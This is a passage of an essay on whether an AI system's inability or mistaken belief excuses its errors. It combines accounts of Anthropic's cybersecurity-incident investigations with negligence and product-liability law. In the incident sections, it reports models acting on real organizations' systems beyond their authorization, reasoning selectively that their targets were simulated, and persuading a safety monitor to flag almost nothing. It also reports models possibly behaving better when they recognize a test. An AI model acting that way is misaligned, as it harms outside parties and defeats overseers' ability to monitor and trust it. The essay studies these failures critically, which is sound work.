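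They also separate motives from enabling factors, such as knowing that nobody will review the email, which only make a model more willing to act on a motive it already has. This distinction matters when someone excuses the behavior as a mistake. A false belief may have removed an obstacle to the act without being the reason for it, and if someone corrects the belief, the system may find another way around the obstacle.

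### An excuse accepted in July

During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, several Claude models acted against the real systems of outside organizations, although Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely excused the models. The company thought the incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment, because it had misinformed the models and they had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation.

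The excuse was that the models had reasonably mistaken something real for a staged exercise. The main evidence for it was the models' own reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated.

Even in July, the excuse fitted some models better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior, whatever it believed.

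### The excuse withdrawn

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the excuse. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It instead found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, which the company had not yet studied as closely.

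Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5, and first tested whether it could recognize a real system. Researchers showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate instance of the model. These instances judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions. It had described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and had not addressed whether the system was real in the other 27%.

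The result shows that Mythos 5 was able to recognize the evidence, but it is weaker proof of bad faith. The separate instances were answering a direct question, and a model may scrutinize evidence less when nobody asks about it. They also judged each piece without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access. A model that trusted that assurance would have had some reason to read ambiguous evidence differently.

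A similar test on an unreleased research model gives a fairer comparison, because it covers a period when the model was trying to work out whether its surroundings were real. The model took 31% of the evidence as a sign of a real system, while separate instances judged that 66% of it was. This gap is much smaller than the previous one, but it is in the same direction.

To test whether Mythos 5 behaved as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic went back to two points in the record, edited the evidence, and let the model continue. At one of these points, just before the model committed to a harmful plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead about 45% of the time whether the evidence pointed to a real system, pointed to a fake one, or was unchanged. If an honest mistake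 had been the main cause, correcting most of it should have clearly lowered that rate.

When researchers added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original course in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether the target was real did affect its behavior, but it acted as though it could proceed unless it was certain that the target was real. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush may sincerely believe that he is shooting at a deer, and he might have stopped only if someone had shouted that a person was there. Few people would accept his belief as an excuse, because he had reason to doubt it and could have waited.

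The model's answers to questions fit this reading. Researchers paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% as the run went on and later to almost nothing, even though evidence of a real system was accumulating. When it conceded some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty that there was none in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked to justify going ahead. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%).

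Part of the explanation may be that the model tends to continue what it has started. A reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since then. In a related result, Aditya and Gerson traced what looked like deception by DeepSeek R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier behavior, which the researchers had written for it.

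### A mistake about permission

Opus 4.7 needed a different test. When Anthropic asked, it identified the company as real in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also claimed to have authorization. It seems to have assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. Researchers therefore varied the evidence about permission as well as the evidence about whether the company was real.

| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
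|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Business record showing a long-established company | 67% |
| Notice from the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it reading without changing anything |
| Forceful instruction that access is prohibited | 0% |

This is much closer to an honest mistake, because correcting the belief mostly corrected the behavior. But the mistake was unreasonable. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and when researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that its actions went beyond what anyone had allowed.

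In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the unreleased research model had stopped its attack once it recognized a real company. But researchers also reran that moment, and the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behavior may have been luck. In another set of reruns, researchers told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its intended target was no longer running. The original exercise had not offered this option, so its designers share responsibility for what the model did, though that doesn't excuse the model's behavior.

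Anthropic is also responsible for how it trained the model. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early forms of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training of this kind lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This suggests the bias was a tendency that better training could have reduced, rather than a fixed limit on the model's abilities.

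### Who checks the excuse

A model's reasoning can persuade whoever reads it. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitors, a model that reviews an agent's actions and flags dangerous ones. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation in Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that nobody was at risk. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's staff had accepted much the same reasoning in July.

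Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and an honest mistake caused by a faulty test would damage its reputation less than a reckless model would. It eventually reached the less flattering conclusion, which makes its findings more credible, but outsiders still cannot repeat most of the experiments. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can examine it.

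METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers conduct these investigations, or at least review them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, giving it access to records and allowing employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and METR does not appear to have published findings yet.

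METR has reviewed a different document, Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that review as relatively lightweight. They had access only to the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Investigating motives requires far more access, because investigators must be able to edit the records and rerun the models.

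### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Investigators can also ask a model the same question many times and see how its errors are distributed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this approach to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

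error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a set of questions, the result is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. It ranges from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

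Suppose the correct dose is 5 mg, and three assistants are each asked for it many times. Assistant A always gives the same answer, while B and C each give two different answers equally often.

| Assistant | Doses stated | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 mg | 8 mg | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 2 mg or 8 mg | 5 mg | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 5 mg or 11 mg | 8 mg | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.5 |

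A and B have equally large errors, but only A's follow a pattern. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers. They tried three versions and got broadly similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Combining several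 answers to the same question made errors more coherent.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that very capable systems working on hard tasks will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The prediction needs testing again because the 2025 models they tested are much weaker than today's, which can work on their own for many hours.

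Even if the prediction is right, error-incoherence does not separate innocent errors from culpable ones. A pharmacy assistant that cannot see a faint decimal point may misread a dose as 25 mg every time, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0 although it has no bad aim. A defender of an AI system might argue that incoherent errors are innocent because a system that fails differently each time is unlikely to be following a plan, but such a system may still be careless. If an assistant checks some labels and not others, its errors will be scattered, and its successes show that it was able to do better. Incoherence is therefore often evidence against the claim that a system was unable to comply.

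The measure also makes rare violations look incoherent. If each run scores 1 when the model breaks a rule and 0 when it complies, the target is 0. A model that breaks the rule in a proportion *p* of runs has an average score of *p*, a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its total error is *p*, and its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that sabotages one run in a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 0.99, almost the highest possible. Mythos 5, which went ahead with its harmful plan in about 45% of reruns from one point, would have an error-incoherence of 0.55.

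Sabotage that happens only when a model thinks nobody is watching would also look random if investigators pooled all the runs. To find the pattern, they would have to separate the runs by whether the model thought someone was watching, which is the purpose of changing one feature at a time.

Variation between runs can also make it hard to see that a system pursues a goal consistently within each run. Mythos 5 might by chance have stopped at several points, but in the run that took place it kept working toward its assigned goal for more than 1,800 actions. The organizations it affected would have taken little comfort from knowing that another run might have gone differently.

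### What reruns cannot recover

Reliable success under similar conditions can show that a system was able to comply, but repeated failures cannot prove that it was unable, because investigators may not have found the right prompt or the system may be underperforming on purpose.

Belief is harder to test than ability. Investigators can record what a model writes and how it acts when the evidence changes, but there may be no clear answer to whether it "really" believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They used a tool that turns Mythos 5's internal activity into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the descriptions contained signs that it was real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence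 that the model had doubts it did not express.

Mistaking a real situation for a fake one is hard to study, because the safe way to study it is in a simulation, where the situation really is fake. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every one of these runs, the model had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. The exercise therefore can't show how often the same models would cause harm after wrongly concluding that a real system was fake.

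It is also unclear why newer models do better. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

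Reruns also measure how often an error occurs, while an excuse concerns one particular error. If the pharmacy assistant reads the saved scan correctly in 97 of 100 reruns, the developer knows that the error was avoidable but may still not know what caused it. The pharmacy chain can help by saving the whole exchange as well as the image, because a rerun with the scan alone would leave out the earlier question about 25 mg tablets that may have misled the assistant.

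## Judging by the system's own ability or by a fixed standard of competence

Reruns may show that the pharmacy assistant could not have read the blurred scan. A human defendant who proved a similar inability would usually still lose a negligence lawsuit. People are liable for negligence when they injure someone through lack of reasonable care, and courts mostly measure that care by a fixed, objective standard, which does not depend on the defendant's abilities.

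### The haystack and the awkward neighbor

In the classic English case, Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land. Decomposing hay gives off heat and can set itself on fire, and over five weeks he received several warnings that the stack was dangerous. He replied that "he would chance it". He built a sort of chimney into the stack as a precaution, but the hay caught fire anyway and the flames destroyed two of Vaughan's cottages.

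Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since it was his misfortune not to be more intelligent. The judges rejected this, reasoning that people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet, so a rule based on it would be too vague to be a rule. They held that the proper test was whether he had been as cautious as a person of ordinary prudence.

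Menlove is a poor example of inability. He may not have been clever enough to work out that the stack would burn, but he could understand a warning, and acting on one takes much less intelligence. The pharmacy assistant had a similar warning, because it had rated its own reading as unreliable.

In *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. imagined a man "born hasty and awkward" who is always having accidents. Heaven may make allowances for him, Holmes wrote, but his neighbors suffer as much from his clumsiness as they would from carelessness, so they require him to meet their standard at his own risk. Holmes added that courts cannot accurately measure a person's powers and limitations.

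The argument that ability is hard to measure is weaker for AI, because a developer can give an assistant the same scan a hundred times, while a court could not test Menlove's judgment that way. The results still depend on the prompt and the training. Holmes's point about the neighbors applies in full, because a mistaken 25 mg dose does a patient the same harm whatever caused the error.

### The learner driver

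In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Lavinia Weston, a learner driver, lost control of the car and injured Eric Nettleship, who was teaching her. She argued that the court should make allowance for her inexperience because he knew she was a beginner. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Lord Justice Megaw preferred a general standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard". However, the court halved Nettleship's compensation because he had been partly in control of the car.

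Lord Denning, who presided, accepted that a learner is not morally at fault. He held Mrs. Weston liable anyway because she had insurance, and he thought the risk should fall on whoever could best bear it. His argument is about who should pay, so it gives no reason to think worse of her.

A developer that calls its pharmacy assistant a "beta" is in effect putting a learner's plate on it. A technician who sees the label should be careful, and one who ignores it may have to share the loss, as Nettleship did. But the patient never sees the label, so it is no reason to lower the standard that protects them.

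*Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)*, a teaching page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, draws the same lesson for junior and student health workers, who must reach the minimum competence that patient safety requires. An English case from 1986, Wilsher v. Essex Area Health Authority, shows how a beginner can do so. A junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings misleading. Most of the judges held him to the standard of his post, with no allowance for inexperience. They still cleared him, because he had asked a senior doctor to check the catheter. The senior doctor, who missed the mistake, was found negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the error had caused the baby's injury.) An AI system can likewise meet a demanding standard by referring a doubtful label to a pharmacist.

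From 1986, Australian courts held that a learner driver owed the supervising passenger only the care to be expected of an inexperienced driver. The High Court of Australia abandoned this standard in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), in which a passenger supervising an inexperienced driver had suffered injuries that the courts valued at more than A$9.5 million. Four judges in the lower courts had tried to work out how far inexperience, rather than some other failing, had caused the accident, and they had reached four different results. Inexperience is also not limited to learners, since it includes visitors who have never driven on the left. Chief Justice Gleeson also saw no good reason to treat inexperience differently from everything else that affects driving, such as temperament, health and alcohol.

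### When courts do make allowances

The main exceptions are for children, physical disability and sudden illness. The American Law Institute sets them out in sections 10 and 11 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law.

- Children: a court compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and treats children under five as incapable of negligence. A child who takes on a dangerous adult activity, such as driving a car, has to meet the adult standard.
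- Physical disability: the comparison is with a reasonably careful person who has the same disability. A blind pedestrian need not see an open trench but should take the precautions that a careful blind person would take.
- Sudden incapacity: someone who passes out or becomes seriously ill is negligent only if they could reasonably have foreseen it.

Adults get no such allowance for a mental or emotional disability, let alone for being slow or clumsy.

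In 1997, the English Court of Appeal decided Mansfield v. Weetabix, a case about a truck driver who failed to take a bend and crashed into a shop. He had a rare condition that starved his brain of sugar, and neither he nor anyone else had reason to suspect it. The court compared him with a competent driver who didn't know he was ill, and found that he had not been negligent. The shop's owners therefore could not recover their loss from him or his employer.

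Holmes explained some of these exceptions by saying that everyone can recognize a distinct defect. People can see that a pedestrian is blind or that a cyclist is seven years old, and can take extra care. A court can also verify such facts more easily than a claim that someone is slow-witted. Even so, allowances for children are hard to apply. After a car hit a 13-year-old girl who had crossed the road behind a school minibus in Scotland, three courts in turn put her share of the responsibility at 90%, 70% and 50%, although they were also weighing the driver's speed.

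An AI system's weaknesses are usually much less visible than a person's blindness. A technician who reads "25 mg" on a screen cannot tell that the assistant struggles with faint decimal points. The comparison works better if the developer has told everyone that the assistant cannot read scans at all. It would then be fair to judge the assistant by what a careful system with that limit would do, which is to ask the technician to type in the label. A memory chip that fails without warning in the middle of a reading is more like the truck driver's illness. But ordinary blurred labels are to be expected at a pharmacy counter, and reading them is an adult's job.

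Under Section 12 of the *Restatement*, a court takes a person's above-average skill or knowledge into account, so that person may be negligent where an ordinary person would not be. If a pharmacist knows from an earlier job that nobody makes a certain medicine in 25 mg tablets, she should act on that knowledge. But a pharmacist who lacks the ordinary knowledge of the profession is still judged as if she had it.

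This asymmetry is justified because the fixed level protects people who can't know how able the other person is, and a skilled person who doesn't use a skill is careless by any standard. An assistant that can detect a forged label from details too fine for the human eye should therefore report the forgery, even though no pharmacist would be at fault for missing it.

### Hart and Honoré on those who fall short

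The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that punishing people by a fixed standard could be unjust. In a 1961 essay on negligence and criminal responsibility, he separated two questions. One is whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken. The other is whether the accused, given their own mental and physical capacities, could have taken them. Hart argued that punishing someone who could not have taken the precautions amounts to punishing them without fault.

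By Hart's test, punishing Menlove for the fire might be fair, since he could have listened to the warnings, but punishing Mrs. Weston would not be, if she was doing all that a beginner can. English criminal law is harsher. As the High Court of Australia recalled, Lord Denning noted in Mrs. Weston's case that a learner's "incompetent best" is no defense.

Hart's demand is persuasive about punishment but much less so about compensation. If Nettleship could recover no damages because his pupil had done her best, he would bear the whole loss caused by her inability. Hart's second question also raises all the difficulties of deciding what someone "could" have done, including how much help and practice to assume.

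Tony Honoré defended the fixed standard in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, so it is fair that they also answer for actions that turn out badly. Honoré argued that this arrangement is fair if it applies to everyone impartially and the people it covers can expect to gain more than they lose. It therefore excludes people who lack a basic capacity to make decisions and carry them out. Honoré thought the law needed a further reason, such as fault or a dangerous activity, to make someone who is responsible in this sense pay compensation.

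The argument works for a learner driver who hits a lamp post today but will enjoy decades of driving. It is little comfort to Holmes's awkward man that most people benefit overall, because he has just enough capacity to count as a participant but loses far more often than his neighbors.

The pharmacy assistant is an odd case for Honoré because it gains nothing from reading labels correctly. The developer collects the fees, and the chain saves on wages. Honoré's argument therefore gives little reason to hold the assistant responsible, but good reason to hold both companies responsible. Neither company resembles the awkward man, since the developer can stop selling the product, and the chain can stop using it, if it loses money. The patient never chose to bet. Hart's objection would become serious again if a prosecutor charged one of the developer's engineers with a crime over the wrong dose,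 because the court should then consider what that engineer could have done.

### Whom an AI system should match

A fixed standard for AI needs a point of comparison. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, argues that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so these rules could let the people who use such systems escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards to the people and organizations that design, deploy and use them. A company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. By this standard, the pharmacy chain must provide service at least as good as a competent human's.

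Ryan Abbott, another law professor, had proposed a rule more favorable to developers in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Manufacturers are often strictly liable for defective products, meaning that they must pay even if they were careful. Abbott would let a manufacturer out of strict liability if it proved that its machine was safer than a reasonable person at a job people used to do. A court would then judge the machine's error for negligence, as it would a person's. He expected that once machines were clearly safer, the "reasonable computer" would become the standard for people, and a person could be negligent for doing worse than the machine. He suggested basing that standard on industry custom, the average system or the safest one.

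The choice matters more as systems improve. Suppose an assistant misreads 8 labels in every 10,000, this year and next, while its competitors get better.

| Benchmark | Errors per 10,000 labels this year | Errors per 10,000 labels next year | Verdict on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent pharmacist | 10 | 10 | Passes both years |
| Average comparable system | 9 | 3 | Passes, then fails |
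| Best available system | 2 | 0.5 | Fails both years |
| The assistant's own usual performance | 8 | 8 | Passes both years |

The human benchmark is easy to understand and gives a developer a stable target, but it can become too lenient. The assistant would still pass long after competing systems had nearly eliminated label-reading errors. The benchmark could even fall if pharmacists got worse at reading labels because they rarely did it themselves.

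A benchmark based on comparable systems rises as the field improves, so a limitation that excused a violation last year may not excuse it now. However, someone has to decide which systems are comparable, and a developer will want the comparison limited to weak ones. The whole industry may also be careless. In the T. J. Hooper case (1932), barges sank in a storm off the American coast while being towed by tugs that had no working radios to pick up weather reports. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

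The best available system is useful evidence against a developer who says that nobody could have done better. But it would be unreasonable to require every system to match it. The release of a better system would immediately put nearly all the others in breach, and some pharmacies could not afford the better one.

Judging a system by its own ability would give the worst systems the easiest standard. An assistant that always guessed would meet it. If a developer replaces the underlying model several times a year, it is also unclear which model's ability should set the standard. Comparing a system with its own past performance is still useful for diagnosis, because a sudden rise above 8 errors in 10,000 would show that something had broken.

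An assistant with a lower error rate than pharmacists may still make errors that no pharmacist would, such as reading a large, clear "2.5" as "25". A pharmacy choosing between the assistant and a human reader should care most about the average error rate, but someone deciding whether to excuse a particular error should ask what a competent reader would have done with the same label. That depends on the reader's caution as well as eyesight. In the case of the missing decimal point, a pharmacist who saw "25" on a smudged label might well have asked for the box.

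A sensible standard would never drop to accommodate a system's limits. Where a system takes over a human's job, the standard would start at the level of a competent human. It would rise once comparable systems are reliably better and widely available, and it would require a system with unusual abilities to use them, as section 12 does for people.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain has chosen the human benchmark for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves on public roads. The principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

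The government published its draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June. The draft would require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as careful and competent drivers. The government regards this as stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or able to drive well but not always willing to. The Law Commissions, Britain's law reform bodies, had earlier put forward the average driver as a possible standard, along with a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Some respondents wanted a standard above careful and competent, given what the technology can do. The government replied that nobody had defined a measurable version of such a standard, and that it would go beyond a planned United Nations regulation and delay vehicles that could save lives.

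The draft cites evidence that the human benchmark may soon be too easy. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, studied 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The government cautions that these results come from one operator and that other companies' vehicles may do worse. The results are also a better guide to how the vehicles compare with an average driver than with a careful one. Since the Act allows a level "higher than" careful and competent, a future government could raise the minimum without a new law.

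The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it because too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to provide the data needed to check it. The draft instead lists behaviors that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. One of its ten principles is that a vehicle should drive itself only within the limits of its design, recognize those limits and have a plan for when it might exceed them. A vehicle that cannot handle snow may therefore still meet the standard if it stays out of snow, but its inability does not excuse driving badly once it has set out.

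The principles mainly govern whether a vehicle gets permission to operate, so they do not settle who pays after a crash. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the date the consultation closed. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, backed the draft as a sensible foundation. Members of Parliament debated the safety of automated vehicles again in November. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that the motor industry's professional body has called for the technicians who work on these vehicles to be required to be competent. China has made a similar choice. Its rules, which take effect on 1 July 2027, require manufacturers to ensure that their autonomous systems can match the safety of human drivers,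 according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The safety that people may expect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), uses a different benchmark. A product, including software such as an AI system, is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of fault, so how hard the developer tried is irrelevant. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on the market, so the best available system is not automatically the standard. But better systems may still change what people have a right to expect.

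Manufacturers do have a defense that resembles the capability excuse. As the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* summarizes it, a manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, whether or not the manufacturer had it. A pharmacy developer could not defend itself by saying that its engineers had never heard of a published test for faint decimal points. Member states may choose not to allow this defense.

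The defense covers flaws that nobody could discover, a much narrower category than flaws that nobody could prevent. An English court applied this distinction in 2001 to a similar defense in the EU's previous directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from donated blood when no test could show which bags carried the virus. Mr. Justice Burton rejected the defense because doctors already knew that some blood was infected. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its assistant sometimes misses decimal points could not use the defense just because it could not tell which scans the assistant would misread.

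A maker's responsibility also lasts longer for software than for a toaster. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if an update within its control, or the lack of one, caused the defect. An assistant that was acceptable when the chain bought it could become defective if its developer didn't fix a dangerous weakness.

The directive entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that go on sale after that date. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that consumers will also be able to claim for lost data.

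ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The patient who took ten times the right dose could therefore use the directive, while a customer like Jake Moffatt, who lost only money because of a chatbot, would need another legal basis. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI under national fault rules, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided in October over reviving the rules.

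## Impossible demands and inability brought about by earlier fault

A fixed standard can require something a particular system can't do, and a badly written rule can require something no system could do. Contract law usually releases people from promises that nobody could keep, but rarely from promises that someone else could have kept. It also tends to deny the excuse to people who caused their own inability.

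### A burned music hall

In 1861, Taylor hired a London music hall from Caldwell for four days of concerts. Six days before the first concert, the hall burned down through nobody's fault, and Taylor sued for the money he had spent on preparations. The judges in Taylor v. Caldwell (1863) accepted that people who make an unqualified promise must normally keep it or pay damages, even if keeping it becomes impossible. But they found that both men had assumed the hall would still exist, so its destruction released them both from the contract.

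The modern American rule, set out in section 261 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts (1981), releases a party when an event makes performance impracticable, the party was not at fault, and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. The commentary contrasts "the thing cannot be done" with "I cannot do it". Someone who merely lacks the capacity to do what they promised is ordinarily still bound, because people who make promises generally take the risk of their own inability.

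If the pharmacy developer promised accurate readings of blurred labels, its assistant's inability to read one falls under "I cannot do it", because a better system could have read the label. If damp had washed off all the ink, nobody could have read it. Even then, section 261 might not excuse the developer, because both companies knew that some labels arrive damaged.

Sometimes performance was impossible from the start. In McRae v. Commonwealth Disposals Commission (1951), an Australian government agency sold McRae the wreck of an oil tanker lying on a named reef. He fitted out a salvage expedition and found that neither the tanker nor the reef existed. The agency could not rely on the impossibility of delivering the wreck, because it had promised that there was one, and it had to pay for the wasted expedition. A developer that advertises a skill its system never had is in much the same position.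 (The "impossibility defense" in criminal law is a different matter, and concerns people who attempt a crime that could not have succeeded, such as a thief who reaches into an empty pocket.)

### Promising an effort or a result

How much inability excuses someone depends on what they promised. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, separate duties of result from duties of effort in article 5.1.4. A party with a duty of effort must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances.

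A party that promised only to make reasonable efforts, and made them, has kept its promise and needs no excuse for failing. But a party's best is not enough if it falls short of the efforts a reasonable person would make. The word "strive" in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec could be read the same way.

Contracts often leave the kind of duty unclear. Article 5.1.5 lists four things to consider: the wording, the price and other terms, how much risk achieving the result normally involves, and how much the other party can influence performance. Copying a number from a clear label is a low-risk task, so the chain could reasonably expect a result. Predicting whether a patient will react badly to a new medicine is much less certain, so the chain could more reasonably expect only care.

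### Laws that demand the impossible

The rule-maker can also be at fault. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. One of them is demanding the impossible, as when Rex makes it a crime to cough, sneeze or faint in his presence. Fuller thought that law exists to guide people's conduct, and a rule against sneezing cannot do this because people cannot choose whether to sneeze.

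Fuller considered the objection that a good teacher often asks pupils to do more than they can, to stretch them. He replied that when the pupils fall short, the teacher can praise what they did achieve. But when a citizen breaks a law that was impossible to follow, an official has to either punish them for something they could not help or ignore the violation, which teaches people to take the law less seriously.

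OpenAI is more like the teacher when it writes a specification that its models can't yet fully meet, as long as it treats the failures as problems to fix. It would be more like Rex if it trained a model by penalizing it whenever it failed to do something impossible, which could teach the model to guess.

Fuller's objection does not rule out strict liability of the kind that the EU imposes on manufacturers. For example, a law can make anyone who uses explosives pay for all the damage without requiring them to blast harmlessly. They know in advance what blasting may cost and can decide not to do it.

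### When the specification contradicts itself

A specification also demands the impossible if no answer could satisfy two of its rules together. Fuller's example is United States v. Cardiff, in which the head of a food company refused to let a federal inspector into his factory. One section of the law allowed inspectors to enter only after obtaining permission, and another made it a crime to refuse permission. The Supreme Court threw out the executive's conviction in 1952 because the law gave no fair warning of what it prohibited.

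Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, searched for similar conflicts in AI specifications. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each set one value against another. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural customers less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it). At least two models' answers differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, some models favored a value that others opposed.

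The researchers then checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five violated it 5 to 13 times more often on the requests that had divided the models most. Many of these requests exposed a conflict between principles. For example, under the Model Spec, a model should assume that users mean well but also restrict dangerous information. If someone asks for risky information that has a legitimate use in research, the model must either risk enabling harm or treat the person as a suspect.

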